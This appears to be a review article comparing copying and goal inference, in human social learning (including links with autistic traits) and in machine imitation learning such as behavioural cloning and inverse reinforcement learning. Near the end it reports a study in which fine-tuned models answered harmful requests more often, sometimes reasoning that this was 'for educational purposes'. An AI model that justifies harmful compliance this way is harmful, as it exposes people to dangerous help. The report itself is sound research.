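Suppose there are two wizards, and a player who visits both before going to the chest makes nine moves and loses 37 points, including 10 for talking to the wizards. A player who knows which wizard has the amulet needs seven moves and one conversation, and loses 26 points. Knowing the right wizard therefore saves 11 points, and since each step of watching loses one point, watching is worthwhile if the expert will reveal the wizard within ten steps. But the expert may be heading for a chest that doesn't require the amulet. Suppose this would become clear after six steps. The player would then still have to visit both wizards, and would lose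 43 points in total. If the expert does need the amulet, the right wizard would become clear after four steps, and the player would lose 30. If both goals are equally likely, the expected loss from watching is 36.5 points, just below the loss from acting alone. If the chance that the expert needs the amulet falls to 40%, the expected loss rises to 37.8 points, and the player should act alone.

Ying and colleagues compared the model with three simpler versions. The Rational Observer weighs costs but doesn't infer what the other character wants or knows. The Mentalizing Observer makes these inferences but ignores costs, and the Naive Observer does neither. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with the number of steps people spent watching.

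| Experiment | Rational Mentalizing | Rational Observer | Mentalizing Observer | Naive Observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 3, first expert | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 3, second expert | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 4, expert | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 4, novice | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.23 | −0.41 |

The researchers set all the model's parameters in advance instead of fitting them to people's choices, which makes the high correlations more impressive. On a stricter measure that also penalises predictions that are consistently too high or too low, the full model scored 0.89 across all four experiments, and no other model scored above 0.21.

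Still, people watched and moved more than the model predicted. The model estimates the points lost by acting as if the player visited every remaining wizard, even though a real player can stop on finding the amulet. In the example, a player who stops then would lose 26 or 37 points with equal probability, or 31.5 on average, so watching would be worth at most five steps instead of ten. A more realistic estimate would therefore reduce the watching the model predicts and widen the gap. Ying and colleagues suggest that people may be curious, or may prefer to gather more evidence than they need.

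### Reliability or expected benefit

A reliability rule gives more weight to whichever source or strategy makes better predictions. The rule in the Rational Mentalizing model depends on how much the next observations will improve the player's own decision. The two rules can conflict, for example when an expert walks straight to an unblocked chest. The expert is knowledgeable and predictable, but a player learns nothing from watching about where the amulet is.

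The fourth experiment provides the clearest evidence for expected benefit. When there were few wizards and the novice was near one of them, people preferred to watch the novice. If the novice visited that wizard and then headed for another, the first one didn't have the amulet, which ruled out a large share of the possibilities. When there were many wizards, the same observation ruled out only a small share of them, and people watched the expert instead. A rule that always favours the more knowledgeable character can't explain this reversal.

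Ying and colleagues conclude that reliability alone doesn't determine when people learn from others. But none of their three rival models estimates reliability from past errors or precision, so they did not directly test the rules used by Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty or by Diaconescu and colleagues. They also kept the point penalties the same throughout. A useful test would be to double the penalty for moving, which would not change the other character's reliability. In the two-wizard example, knowing the right wizard would then save 17 points instead of 11, so people should be willing to watch for longer.

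Both rules could also be right if they apply to different decisions. People might use expected benefit to decide whether to gather more information, then use reliability to decide how to combine what they have gathered. This would fit Levy and colleagues' finding that higher stakes did not make people infer goals more often. Their participants had to watch the demonstrations whatever the stakes, and copying could have saved them only mental effort. In the treasure game, by contrast, participants could see what they would give up by watching.

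Charpentier and colleagues argue that general theories based on expected value and mental effort need to account for evidence of reliability signals. Conversely, a mixture-of-experts theory would have to explain why people in the treasure game sometimes choose to watch the less knowledgeable character.

### When goal inference selects whom to copy

Copying and goal inference can work in sequence, although arbitration models usually treat them as competitors. An observer can first infer what several people want or know, then copy the most suitable person.

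In a group search task by Hawkins and colleagues (2023), which Ying and colleagues describe, learning from others tended to take less effort than searching alone once a participant could infer who knew where the goal was. Everyone in that task was looking for the same thing, so participants mainly had to judge who knew where it was. When people want different things, an observer also has to judge whose goals match their own. Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023), in *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, propose that people prefer to copy those who seem to share their preferences. They argue that people can judge this from very little evidence by assuming that others fall into groups with similar tastes.

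The treasure game shows that goal inference can also help people decide which part of someone's behaviour to copy. A player might follow an expert to the right wizard, then head for a different chest. Copying the whole route would lead to the expert's goal instead of the player's own, and ignoring the expert would mean searching for the amulet alone.

The token-task controller can't represent this kind of cooperation, because it calculates the two predictions separately and then averages them. Suppose an observer knows that blue tokens are valuable and watches two demonstrators, one collecting blue tokens and the other collecting red. The observer could work out who wants blue and then repeat that person's choices without comparing the machines' odds. Every choice would look like copying, even though the observer used goal inference to select the demonstrator. This would be especially useful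 when the odds are flat, because the machines are then hard to compare. In those blocks, a shift toward copying would not necessarily mean that the observer had stopped inferring goals.

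## How people differ in strategy, and the link with autistic traits

Most of the studies described so far fitted several models to a whole group and applied the best one to everyone, so people could differ in the model's parameters but not in the kind of strategy they used. In two large online projects, Charpentier, Qianying Wu and others instead sorted people by the model that fitted each of them best. They also looked for links between a person's strategy and traits associated with autism, a developmental condition that affects social communication.

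### Experience or observation

*Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning* (2024) compares learning from one's own results with learning from another player's choices. The researchers recruited US residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They analysed data from 126 people in a first study and 493 in a second.

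The task had an orange token and a blue token, and at any moment one was more likely to earn points. On each of 160 trials, the participant first watched another player choose between two boxes and saw which token came out. One box dispensed mostly orange tokens and the other mostly blue. The other player knew which token was more likely to earn points, but had to learn which box to open to get it. The participant then picked a token directly and saw how many points it earned, from 0 to 99. Participants believed they were watching a recording of a real person, but a simple learning program made the choices.

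Participants chose tokens while the other player chose boxes, so they could not copy the other player's choice. Watching helped only if they worked out which token the other player wanted. Suppose an observer thinks box A dispenses an orange token 70% of the time and box B does so 30% of the time. In the researchers' model, the observer gives orange a 70% chance of being the better token if the other player opens A, and a 30% chance if the other player opens B. The experiment therefore compared goal inference with personal experience, not with copying.

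The odds for the boxes and the tokens each alternated between 80–20 and 60–40, and the better token changed at least once every 20 trials. Participants picked the better token 58% of the time in the first study and 60% in the second, compared with 50% for guessing. They relied more on observation when the boxes had recently been predictable, and more on experience when their own recent results had been consistent.

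### Five models and no clear winner

The researchers fitted five models to each person's choices:

- *Experience only* keeps a running score for each token, based on the participant's own results, with a boost for large recent payouts.
- *Observation only* infers which token the other player wants.
- *Fixed mixture* combines the two and gives observation the same share of control throughout.
- *Dynamic arbitration* combines them but changes that share from trial to trial.
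- *No relevant learning* covers habits such as favouring one colour, pressing the same button again, or choosing the same side as the other player.

In the arbitration model, the reliability rating for observation rises when the boxes dispense the expected tokens, and the rating for experience rises when the participant's own results match expectations. A large recent payout also raises the rating for experience, so that rating partly reflects reward. For someone with no personal bias, the weight on observation can range from about 0.12 to 0.88, a much wider range than in the revised token-task controller.

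This set includes a comparison missing from the 2020 token-task study, between a fixed mixture and a changing one (arbitration). The two models have the same number of parameters and performed almost equally well. On blocks left out of the fitting, arbitration had an accuracy of 59.5% in the first study and 60.8% in the second, compared with 59.3% and 60.7% for the fixed mixture. On a score that also penalises extra parameters, the fixed mixture did slightly better in both studies.

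The researchers then assigned each person to the model that best explained that person's choices.

| Best-fitting model | First study (126 people) | Second study (493 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed mixture | 11.1% | 32.5% |
| Dynamic arbitration | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| Observation only | 31.8% | 19.3% |
| Experience only | 16.7% | 4.9% |
| No relevant learning | 19.8% | 16.8% |

No model fit more than a third of the people in either study. The exact shares are unreliable, because the fixed mixture's share almost tripled between the two studies even though both samples came from the same website. That change is too large to be explained by chance.

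Individual assignments are also uncertain, because the method assigns each person to the most probable model even when another is almost as probable. The researchers generated 100 artificial datasets from each model and confirmed that their method could identify which model had generated each set of 100, but this test doesn't show how often the method would misclassify one person.

In both studies, people in the arbitration group shifted between experience and observation more than people in the fixed-mixture group. But the researchers used the same choices to form the groups and to compare them, so some difference was almost inevitable. A fairer test would sort people by their choices in half of the blocks and compare them on the other half.

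### What this means for samples of 30

A laboratory sample of 30 is too small to establish which strategy is most common. If the shares from the larger study held in such a sample, about ten people would use a fixed mixture, eight would arbitrate, six would rely only on observation, one or two only on experience, and five would learn nothing relevant. By chance, arbitrators would outnumber users of a fixed mixture in roughly three such samples out of ten, even though they are less common overall.

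A model can also perform best for a group without describing most of its members. In the token task, the arbitration model can describe someone who almost always copies, or almost always infers goals, by giving that person an extreme bias toward one strategy. It could therefore have outperformed both single-strategy models in the 2020 study even if half the group only copied and the other half only inferred goals.

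Differences between people also affect the brain results, because the quantities computed from the winning model are partly noise for anyone who wasn't using it. If only 10 of 30 participants tracked how well copying was working, for example, the group average could easily miss the signal.

The share of online participants using each strategy may not apply to the laboratory, where participants have fewer distractions. The best models predicted about 76% of choices in the token task, compared with 61% here, and the two tasks involve different strategies. Still, the 2020 study did not sort its participants by strategy, so there is no evidence that they all used the same one.

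### Anxiety and autistic traits

Participants in both studies also completed questionnaires about anxiety, depression, social anxiety and autistic traits. Answers to these questionnaires overlap heavily, so the researchers used factor analysis to find sets of questions that people tend to answer in similar ways. They found eight such sets, or factors, in pooled data from 568 people. The strategy groups differed mainly on autistic traits and on anxiety centred on disturbing or obsessive thoughts.

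People who showed no relevant learning (non-learners) tended to have more autistic traits and less of this anxiety, while arbitrators showed the reverse. Non-learners scored about half a standard deviation higher on autistic traits than people who used a fixed mixture, and arbitrators scored 0.64 standard deviations higher on anxiety than non-learners. The analysis controlled for age, gender, education and cognitive ability.

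The link with anxiety was unexpected, since earlier research had found that anxious people have trouble adapting when uncertainty changes. It may also be unreliable, because the groups did not differ in their total scores on the trait anxiety questionnaire (p = 0.67), and the researchers had to pool the two samples, so they could not use one to replicate the other. The link with autistic traits is hard to interpret because people may fail to learn for many reasons, including low motivation or limited working memory.

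### Goal inference in the token task

The second project used the token task, so it could separate copying from goal inference. Wu's *Emulation and Imitation during Observational Learning* summarises the study, which appeared in *Nature Mental Health* in 2024. *Autistic traits linked to specific pattern of social learning, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) reports that the team recruited 943 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, then another 352 through Prolific to check the results.

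Wu's team fitted five models: one-step copying, goal inference, a fixed mixture of the two, dynamic arbitration between them, and irrelevant habits. They sorted people into four strategy groups. The goal-inferrers had the lowest autistic trait scores and the non-learners had the highest. The mixed-strategy group included both fixed and changing mixtures of copying and goal inference, so the grouping can't show how many people adjusted the balance during the task.

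The team also found that people with more autistic traits had a lower emulation bias, which is a person's fixed preference for goal inference in the arbitration model. Charpentier, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported a correlation of −0.15 between the two in an earlier analysis of 901 participants, *Computational Characterization of Social Inference Deficits Associated With Autism Traits*.

The correlation between autistic traits and emulation bias is weak. It accounts for about 2% of the variation between people, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.09 to −0.22. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone with above-average autistic traits has about a 55% chance of having a below-average emulation bias, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. A study of 30 people would detect a correlation this small only about one time in eight.

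The team's conference abstract in *Leveraging social cognitive neuroscience tools to characterize heterogeneity in Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Cognitive Neuroscience Society, 2024) reports that people with more autistic traits tended to emulate less, but not to imitate less. The finding held in both samples and after the team controlled for random choices and irrelevant habits.

The arbitration model divides all control between copying and emulation, so a lower emulation bias gives copying a larger share. But a person can infer goals less without copying more than other people do, if habits or guesses govern the remaining choices. Wu told Dolan that some participants did neither, and instead did things like always choosing red. This tendency was also associated with autistic traits, so a low emulation bias shouldn't be read as a sign that someone is a copier.

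Differences in attention could also produce some of the same pattern, without any special difficulty in understanding goals. Wu's doctoral thesis contains the token-task study alongside an eye-tracking study of more than 1,300 adults (Wu (2026), in *Large-Scale Computational Phenotyping of Social Cognition in Autism*). When they watched videos of group conversations, autistic participants looked less at whoever was speaking and more at irrelevant distractions. Someone who missed some of the demonstrator's choices would find goal inference harder, because it often requires combining several choices, but would have less trouble with one-step copying.

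Social anxiety could also have explained the link between autistic traits and lower emulation, because the team measured autistic traits with the Social Responsiveness Scale, a 65-question form that includes items about feeling tense around other people. To separate the two, they ran a factor analysis on the scale. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2025) report in *Variability and stability of autistic traits in the general population* that 32 questions formed a broad factor for autistic traits, while nine formed another for unease in company and a preference for being alone. Lower emulation was associated with autistic social difficulties but not with social anxiety.

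### A visible target and a hidden aim

However, autistic people seem to have more difficulty copying movements. Edwards (2014), in *A Meta‐Analysis of Imitation Abilities in Individuals With Autism Spectrum Disorders*, combined 53 studies and found that autistic people scored 0.81 standard deviations lower on imitation on average. But according to Forbes, Pan and Hamilton (2016), in *Reduced Mimicry to Virtual Reality Avatars in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, autistic people did worse when they had to copy both the form and the goal of an action, and performed normally when they had to copy only the goal.

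Forbes and colleagues call copying the goal "emulation". In their terms, autistic people have intact emulation but weaker imitation of form. In the token task, however, people with more autistic traits show weaker emulation and no difference in imitation.

Their own experiment helps explain the difference. Twenty-six autistic and 25 non-autistic adults sat at a table with four red circles on it and watched an animated character on a screen point to three matching circles. The experimenters told them to point to the same three. The character's finger rose about 11 centimetres between circles on some trials and 3 on others, but the height was irrelevant to the instructions.

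Both groups raised their fingers higher after watching the higher movements. The increase was smaller in the autistic group, but this difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). The autistic group pointed to the wrong circles on 3.9% of trials and the other group on 2.3%, which was not a significant difference either. However, the pointing task was so easy that a modest difficulty with goals could have gone unnoticed.

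The "goal" in this experiment was a red circle everyone could see. Participants had to notice where the character pointed, but they didn't have to work out why. A one-step copier in the token task does much the same by choosing the machine the demonstrator chose. Goal copying in the movement task is therefore closer to imitation in the token task than to emulation.

| What the observer does | Movement task | Token task |
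|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the style of a movement | Somewhat less in the autistic group | Not measured |
| Reproduces a visible target or choice | No significant difference between groups | Unrelated to autistic traits |
| Infers a hidden aim | Not tested | Less with more autistic traits |

The results no longer conflict when arranged this way. In the only row with results from both tasks, copying a visible target or choice is unaffected in each. The same interpretation may fit much of the meta-analysis, since an observer can often reproduce a result without understanding the goal behind it. It would not fit studies in which the demonstrator fails and the observer has to guess the intended result.

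This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't prove that people with more autistic traits have difficulty with hidden goals specifically. The movement task compared people with and without an autism diagnosis, while the token task measured traits in the general population. The token task also requires more reasoning, including a comparison of the machines' odds that doesn't involve understanding another person.

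The practice version of the token task, which names the valuable token, could isolate that comparison. If people with more autistic traits did as well as others in that version but worse when they had to watch a demonstrator, their difficulty would be in learning from the demonstrator. Another version could reveal the valuable token through equally complicated clues that don't come from a person. If they also did worse there, that would suggest a general difficulty with inference rather than a social one.

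### Learning what other people like

Gabriela Rosenblau's group at George Washington University studied how autistic people learn other people's preferences. In 2021, the group found that autistic adolescents guessed their peers' preferences from their own, while non-autistic adolescents combined general knowledge about peers with feedback. This difference in strategy did not appear in a larger study published in *Nature Mental Health* in June 2026.

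Dolan (2026), in *Unpredictable preferences, not flawed learning, drive social misunderstandings in autism*, describes the three experiments. In the first, 255 autistic adolescents, 125 non-autistic adolescents and 228 non-autistic adults rated how much they liked 120 foods and activities. The autistic adolescents' tastes varied more from person to person. In the second, 191 non-autistic adults guessed a teenager's ratings and saw the correct answer after each guess. About half learned about autistic teenagers and half about non-autistic ones, without being told which. In the third, 202 autistic adolescents did the same task.

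The same model best described both the adults and the autistic adolescents. In this model, people use feedback about one item to revise their guesses about similar items, so learning that someone loves sushi changes the guess for other fish more than the guess for roller skating. Both groups improved with feedback and made larger errors when learning about autistic teenagers. Among the autistic adolescents, those with more autistic traits updated their guesses more slowly, and those with more rigid behaviour made more errors.

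Accounts of the study differ on whether it supports the "double empathy problem", the theory that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other because they experience the world differently. George Washington University's *GW Study Provides New Insights into How Autistic and Non-Autistic People Learn* (2026) presents the findings as new evidence for the theory, while the abstract of the preprint, *Rethinking the double empathy problem*, says they contradict it. The preprint's description fits the accuracy results better. If each group understood its own members best, autistic adolescents should have predicted other autistic adolescents more accurately, but they did worse. The university's statement emphasises that misunderstandings may arise because autistic people's tastes are more varied, rather than because they learn differently.

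The study is compatible with the token-task results. Its participants saw the correct answer after every guess, so they never had to infer a preference from someone's choices, and they had no choices to copy. People could learn normally from explicit feedback and still be less inclined to work out a hidden goal. The comparison between groups is imperfect because the autistic learners were adolescents and the non-autistic learners were adults. Some autistic participants could not finish the task because its rules were too demanding, so the results may not apply to people with greater support needs.

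### Traits, diagnosis and online questionnaires

Wu's team did not confirm whether any participant in the token-task study had an autism diagnosis. Wu told Dolan that the findings apply to autistic traits as a dimension of personality, and that the team's next step is to test people with a diagnosis.

A high score on an autism questionnaire is an imperfect substitute for a diagnosis. PsyPost's *New study finds online self-reports may not accurately reflect clinical autism diagnoses* describes research in which people recruited online for their high scores reported about as many autistic traits as people with a clinical diagnosis. But the online group had more symptoms of social anxiety and avoidant personality disorder, and its overall profile looked more like that of socially anxious people. The Transmitter's *Comparing autism traits* describes a similar problem with another questionnaire,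 the AQ-S. It measured the same kinds of traits in autistic people and in the general population, but a given score did not indicate the same level of those traits in both groups.

Online samples also differ from laboratory samples. Wu and colleagues compared 2,332 online participants with 494 laboratory participants, none selected for having autism, and found that the online group scored about 19 points higher on the Social Responsiveness Scale. The gap shrank to 6 points after the researchers accounted for anxiety, social anxiety, depression, age, gender and date. They suggest that people who are uncomfortable around others may prefer online studies to visiting a laboratory.

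Careless answers are a more direct reason to doubt the link with emulation. Each of the scale's 65 questions is worth 0 to 3 points, so someone who answers at random will get about 97 points on average, well above the usual cutoff of 69 for mild to moderate autism. If the same person also clicks at random in the token task, they will look like a non-learner with many autistic traits. A few such people could create a false correlation between autistic traits and poor learning.

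Researchers can catch many careless participants by looking for long runs of identical answers or contradictory answers to similar questions. Wu and colleagues excluded 18% of their online participants and 16% of their laboratory participants for such answers, and they note that both of the 2024 studies used similar checks. The token-task result was also specific to emulation, whereas random clicking should weaken copying too. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, though the correlation is small enough that even a few careless participants could affect it.

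The questionnaire scores are fairly stable. When 203 online participants retook the questionnaire two and a half to nearly four years later, the test–retest reliability was 0.73, where 1 means perfect agreement. It was 0.80 for 44 laboratory participants, which was not significantly different. At a reliability of 0.73, errors in measuring traits would weaken a true correlation of −0.18 to the observed −0.15, so better questionnaires alone would not reveal a strong relationship.

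Emulation bias may be less stable than the questionnaire scores, since it comes from a limited number of choices in a single session. Having people play the token task twice, months apart, would show whether it is a lasting trait or depends on how someone approached the game that day. Wu told Dolan that the task might one day help diagnose or assess autism. That would require a much larger difference between diagnosed and undiagnosed people than the one linked to autistic traits so far, because we can infer almost nothing about any one person from a correlation of −0.15.

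## Copying and goal inference in machines

Engineers who want a machine to learn from demonstrations can also choose between copying and inference. Behavioural cloning trains the machine to do what the demonstrator did. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward that would explain the demonstrations, then looks for the best way to earn it. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) describe this difference as learning how an expert solves a task versus learning why the expert acts that way. Inverse reinforcement learning also inspired Collette and colleagues' model of human inference.

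### The two objectives

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Cloning looks for the policy that makes the demonstrated actions most probable, which means minimising

cloning loss = −Σ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the policy gives action *a* in situation *s*, and the sum runs over all demonstrated pairs.

Inverse reinforcement learning also tries to make the demonstrated actions probable, but the probabilities have to come from a reward. One common version assumes that the demonstrator follows a softmax rule:

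probability of *a* in *s* ∝ e^(β × Q(*s*, *a*))

Q(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the demonstrator can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. Once the learner has found a reward that fits the demonstrator's actions, it searches for the policy that earns the most reward in its own situation.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, illustrates the difference with a driver who turns right at an intersection. Suppose the driver is going to a hospital and turns right on 19 of 20 trips. The trip takes 5 minutes turning right and 8 minutes turning left. A clone learns to turn right 95% of the time. An inverse learner that assumes the driver dislikes travelling infers a penalty of about 0.98 per minute, which gives the same 95% when β is 1.

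Roadworks then add 10 minutes to the right-hand road. None of the clone's demonstrations included roadworks, and if it treats the intersection as unchanged, it still turns right 95% of the time. The inverse learner compares 15 minutes with 8 and turns right about 0.1% of the time.

### How a clone's errors add up

Cloning is simple and fast. It needs no reward and no knowledge of how the environment responds to actions (*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, 2026). Its best-known weakness is *compounding error*. The demonstrations cover only situations the expert reached, so one mistake can take the clone somewhere unfamiliar, where it is more likely to make another.

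In 2010, Ross and Bagnell showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose a clone has probability ε of making an error at each step and cannot recover from its first error. In a task of *H* steps, the first error comes at step *t* with probability ε(1 − ε)^(*t*−1), and the clone loses the remaining *H* − *t* + 1 steps. When errors are rare, the expected loss is about ε*H*²/2. With an error rate of 0.1%, a clone loses on average about 5 steps of a 100-step task but 19 steps of a 200-step task.

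A standard remedy is to let the learner act, then ask the expert what the learner should have done in the situations it reached. This often helps in practice, but the same paper proves that it offers no advantage in the worst case.

More recent theory suggests that the quadratic growth is often avoidable. Under the classic bound, if a task gives a reward at every step, a learner needs four times as many demonstrations to do equally well when the task's length doubles. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that with the logarithmic loss above, twice as many are enough. If the total reward doesn't grow with the task's length, the learner needs no more than before. They also trained clones on a simulated walking task and an Atari game, and longer tasks did not make the clones worse.

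These results hold only if the clone uses one rule throughout the task and can represent the expert's policy exactly. The improvement from four times to twice as many demonstrations also assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. If the expert acts partly at random, the growth can be quadratic again.

Most models can't represent their demonstrator exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that a small mismatch can then grow with the length of the sequence. The result applies to language models because learning to predict the next token of a text (a word or part of a word) is a form of cloning. Any training method that scores a model one token at a time has this problem in the worst case, even when a much better version of the same model exists. Other methods can avoid it in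 principle, but the one Rohatgi and colleagues identify is too slow to use.

The problem can be worse for robots, whose actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the errors of a simple, smooth clone can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if small disturbances would die out on their own. In a simulation they designed to be difficult, random control inputs eventually did better than every learned policy. Clones that planned four or eight actions at a time did better than those that planned one, and the researchers prove that sufficiently varied demonstrations can also prevent the exponential growth. Inferring a reward does not solve the problem by itself, because the proof covers any method that learns only from the expert's data,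 without trying out its own actions.

### What inference costs

An inverse learner usually has to practise in its environment, which takes time and can be dangerous. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019) add in *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* that many methods solve a complete planning problem every time they adjust their estimate of the reward. Some newer methods avoid this repeated planning.

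The learner also needs a model of how the demonstrator turns goals into actions. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) compares three common assumptions: one is that the demonstrator always acts optimally, and the other two allow for some randomness. In the driving example, if the driver always acts optimally, no positive penalty per minute can explain the single left turn, so the learner has to conclude that the driver doesn't care about time. The softmax rule instead treats the left turn as an occasional departure from the faster route.

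Even with the correct model and unlimited demonstrations, more than one reward fits the driver's choices. The driver might dislike long trips or might just like the right-hand road. A bonus of 2.94 for taking that road, whatever the travel time, also produces a right turn 95% of the time. The two rewards lead to the same behaviour until the roadworks begin. A learner that assumes the driver dislikes long trips then turns left, while one that assumes the driver likes the road keeps turning right as often as the clone does.

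Lazzati and Metelli describe three ways to handle this ambiguity. A learner can pick any reward that fits, choose the policy that does least badly under the worst possible reward, or average over the rewards that fit. They prefer averaging, but show that treating all rewards within a fixed range as equally likely implicitly favours some behaviours over others. Their method corrects this bias, but it can't identify the demonstrator's actual reward.

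The ambiguity also makes cloning and inference harder to tell apart. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that the usual way of cloning text is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning, so a cloned language model contains an implicit reward for every token. They extracted this reward and used it to improve their models' ability to follow instructions. But an implicit reward can fit the old behaviour perfectly without predicting what the demonstrator would do in a new situation.

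### Which approach generalises better

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) compared cloning with inverse reinforcement learning on the same demonstrations. For cloning, it used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model to reproduce expert answers. For inverse reinforcement learning, one model played two roles, writer and critic. The writer reasons about a question and then answers it. The critic sees that answer beside an expert's and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The writer earns a reward when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, so the critic's judgement replaces a known reward.

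The researchers also trained models by ordinary reinforcement learning with a program that checks answers, where such a program was available.

| Task | Model size (parameters) | Cloning | Inverse reinforcement learning | Learning with an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining four numbers to make 24 (accuracy) | 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| General mathematics (accuracy) | 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
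| Poetry (share of wins against an expert's poem) | 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored 44.2% in mathematics before any of this training, so cloning gave it no benefit. Inverse reinforcement learning also beat cloning in the smaller models tested on mathematics and poetry.

Part of the advantage may come from reasoning before answering, because the cloned models learned only the experts' final answers. Cai and colleagues tested this by having the original model write a justification for each expert answer, then training the cloned models on both. In mathematics, this raised the larger model's accuracy to 48.6%, still well short of the 57.5% reached through goal inference. Another language model, GPT-5, judged the poems, so those results depend on its judgments. The test questions also came from the same collections as the training questions, so the experiment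 shows that the models learned these tasks better through inference, but doesn't test whether inference also works better when the task changes.

Other researchers have tested transfer to new tasks, but they usually compare cloning with reinforcement learning on a *known* reward. In 2025, Chu and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. Later studies suggest the difference depends largely on how the clones were trained.

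Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 20,480 mathematics problems with worked reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model was better at mathematics but only slightly better, or worse, at other tasks. After eight passes, its score on a graduate-level science test had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%, and its coding score from 37.5% to 55.1%. Even training on worked examples from a simple arithmetic game raised the science score to 53.0%. Cloning can therefore pass on useful habits, such as checking an answer, as well as particular solutions. Keßler and colleagues' simulated learners similarly gained more from an expert than just its routes.

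However, weaker models tended to copy the length of the reasoning without gaining much from it. The training also made models more likely to answer harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the answer was "for educational purposes". When Ren and colleagues removed the reasoning from the examples, safety declined much less, which suggests that copying the style of reasoning caused the decline.

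Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that earlier comparisons gave models trained by cloning too little data. In their setup, reinforcement learning produced eight attempts at each mathematics problem, while cloning normally used one correct answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model both ways and tested it on twelve tasks outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Cloning with one answer per problem fell short of 43.8, but cloning with about 138,000 attempts, including incorrect ones, matched it, and the best mixture of data exceeded it.

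This is strong evidence against the idea that cloning can only memorise. But 90% of the best mixture came from a model already trained by reinforcement learning, so the clone was copying behaviour learned from a reward. Because the reward was known from the start, the experiment also can't show whether inferring one would have helped.

*Physical AI* (2026), a robotics survey, takes a similar view of cloning and recommends tracing failures to causes such as gaps in the demonstrations or changed conditions before blaming the method. Better data won't always replace inference, though. In the driving example, more trips without roadworks would not teach the clone what to do when roadworks begin.

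### Machines that infer goals from a few actions

Goal inference is most attractive when demonstrations are scarce. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) presents a system that uses one to three demonstrations to write a short program describing the task, such as putting utensils in a pot upright and in order of size. When the objects or their positions change, the system uses the program to plan new movements for a robot arm instead of replaying the old ones.

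A model that handles images and text proposes several programs, and the system scores them by Bayesian updating. To estimate how probable the demonstrations are under each program, a planner works out other ways the demonstrator could have achieved the same goal. A detour suggests a hidden subgoal only if a more direct route was available. If someone keeps a mug upright while moving it, the system compares this with the many movements that would have tilted it and infers that keeping it upright was probably part of the task.

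In new layouts with new objects, the system's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of comparison systems after one demonstration, and 28 points higher after three. The comparison systems also used an image-and-text model and a planner, but they did not check their guesses against the demonstrations in this way. The result supports adding that check, but it does not compare inference with cloning. The system needs a planner that can already work out how to pick up, move and place objects, and it must simulate many possible movements to score each program.

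Han, Bao and colleagues (2025) also combined a learned reward with planning in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*. They tested their method on a real navigation task with as little as one demonstration. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) compares a model's inferences with people's. Participants saw an agent's first action and judged which of two final arrangements it was trying to achieve. The model's inferences matched participants' judgments more closely than the alternative models' inferences did, including those of a model based on a conventional robot planner.

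### Whether any machine switches between the two

Charpentier and colleagues propose that people shift between copying actions and inferring goals according to a running estimate of reliability. No published artificial system appears to shift between cloning and reward inference in this way, though the closest systems share part of the design.

Some systems combine copying and goal inference in a fixed way. *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes systems in which one component predicts the state the demonstrator is trying to reach and another determines how to reach it. Torabi and colleagues describe a method that adds a cloning loss to a reinforcement learning loss. This resembles a fixed mixture, but the reward is given rather than inferred.

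Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis review other methods, which give an expert's data less influence when it seems unreliable. These methods assess the expert, but not whether copying or inferring goals is the better way to learn from them.

Some robots switch modes during a task. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), a robot asks a human to take over when a learned score for its intended action crosses a threshold, and resumes control when its own choices come close enough to the human's. In *BEAC* (2025), a robot that can't see an object uses its estimate of the hidden situation to switch between exploring and carrying out the task. Both robots learn their policies by imitation, so neither can switch to goal inference.

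The treasure-hunt model also re-evaluates its decision at every step. In an earlier version of that study, *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), it spent an average of 76.7 points per game, close to the 77.4 spent by human players, while a model that always watched first spent 86.0. But the treasure-hunt model chooses only between watching and acting alone, and has no option to copy.

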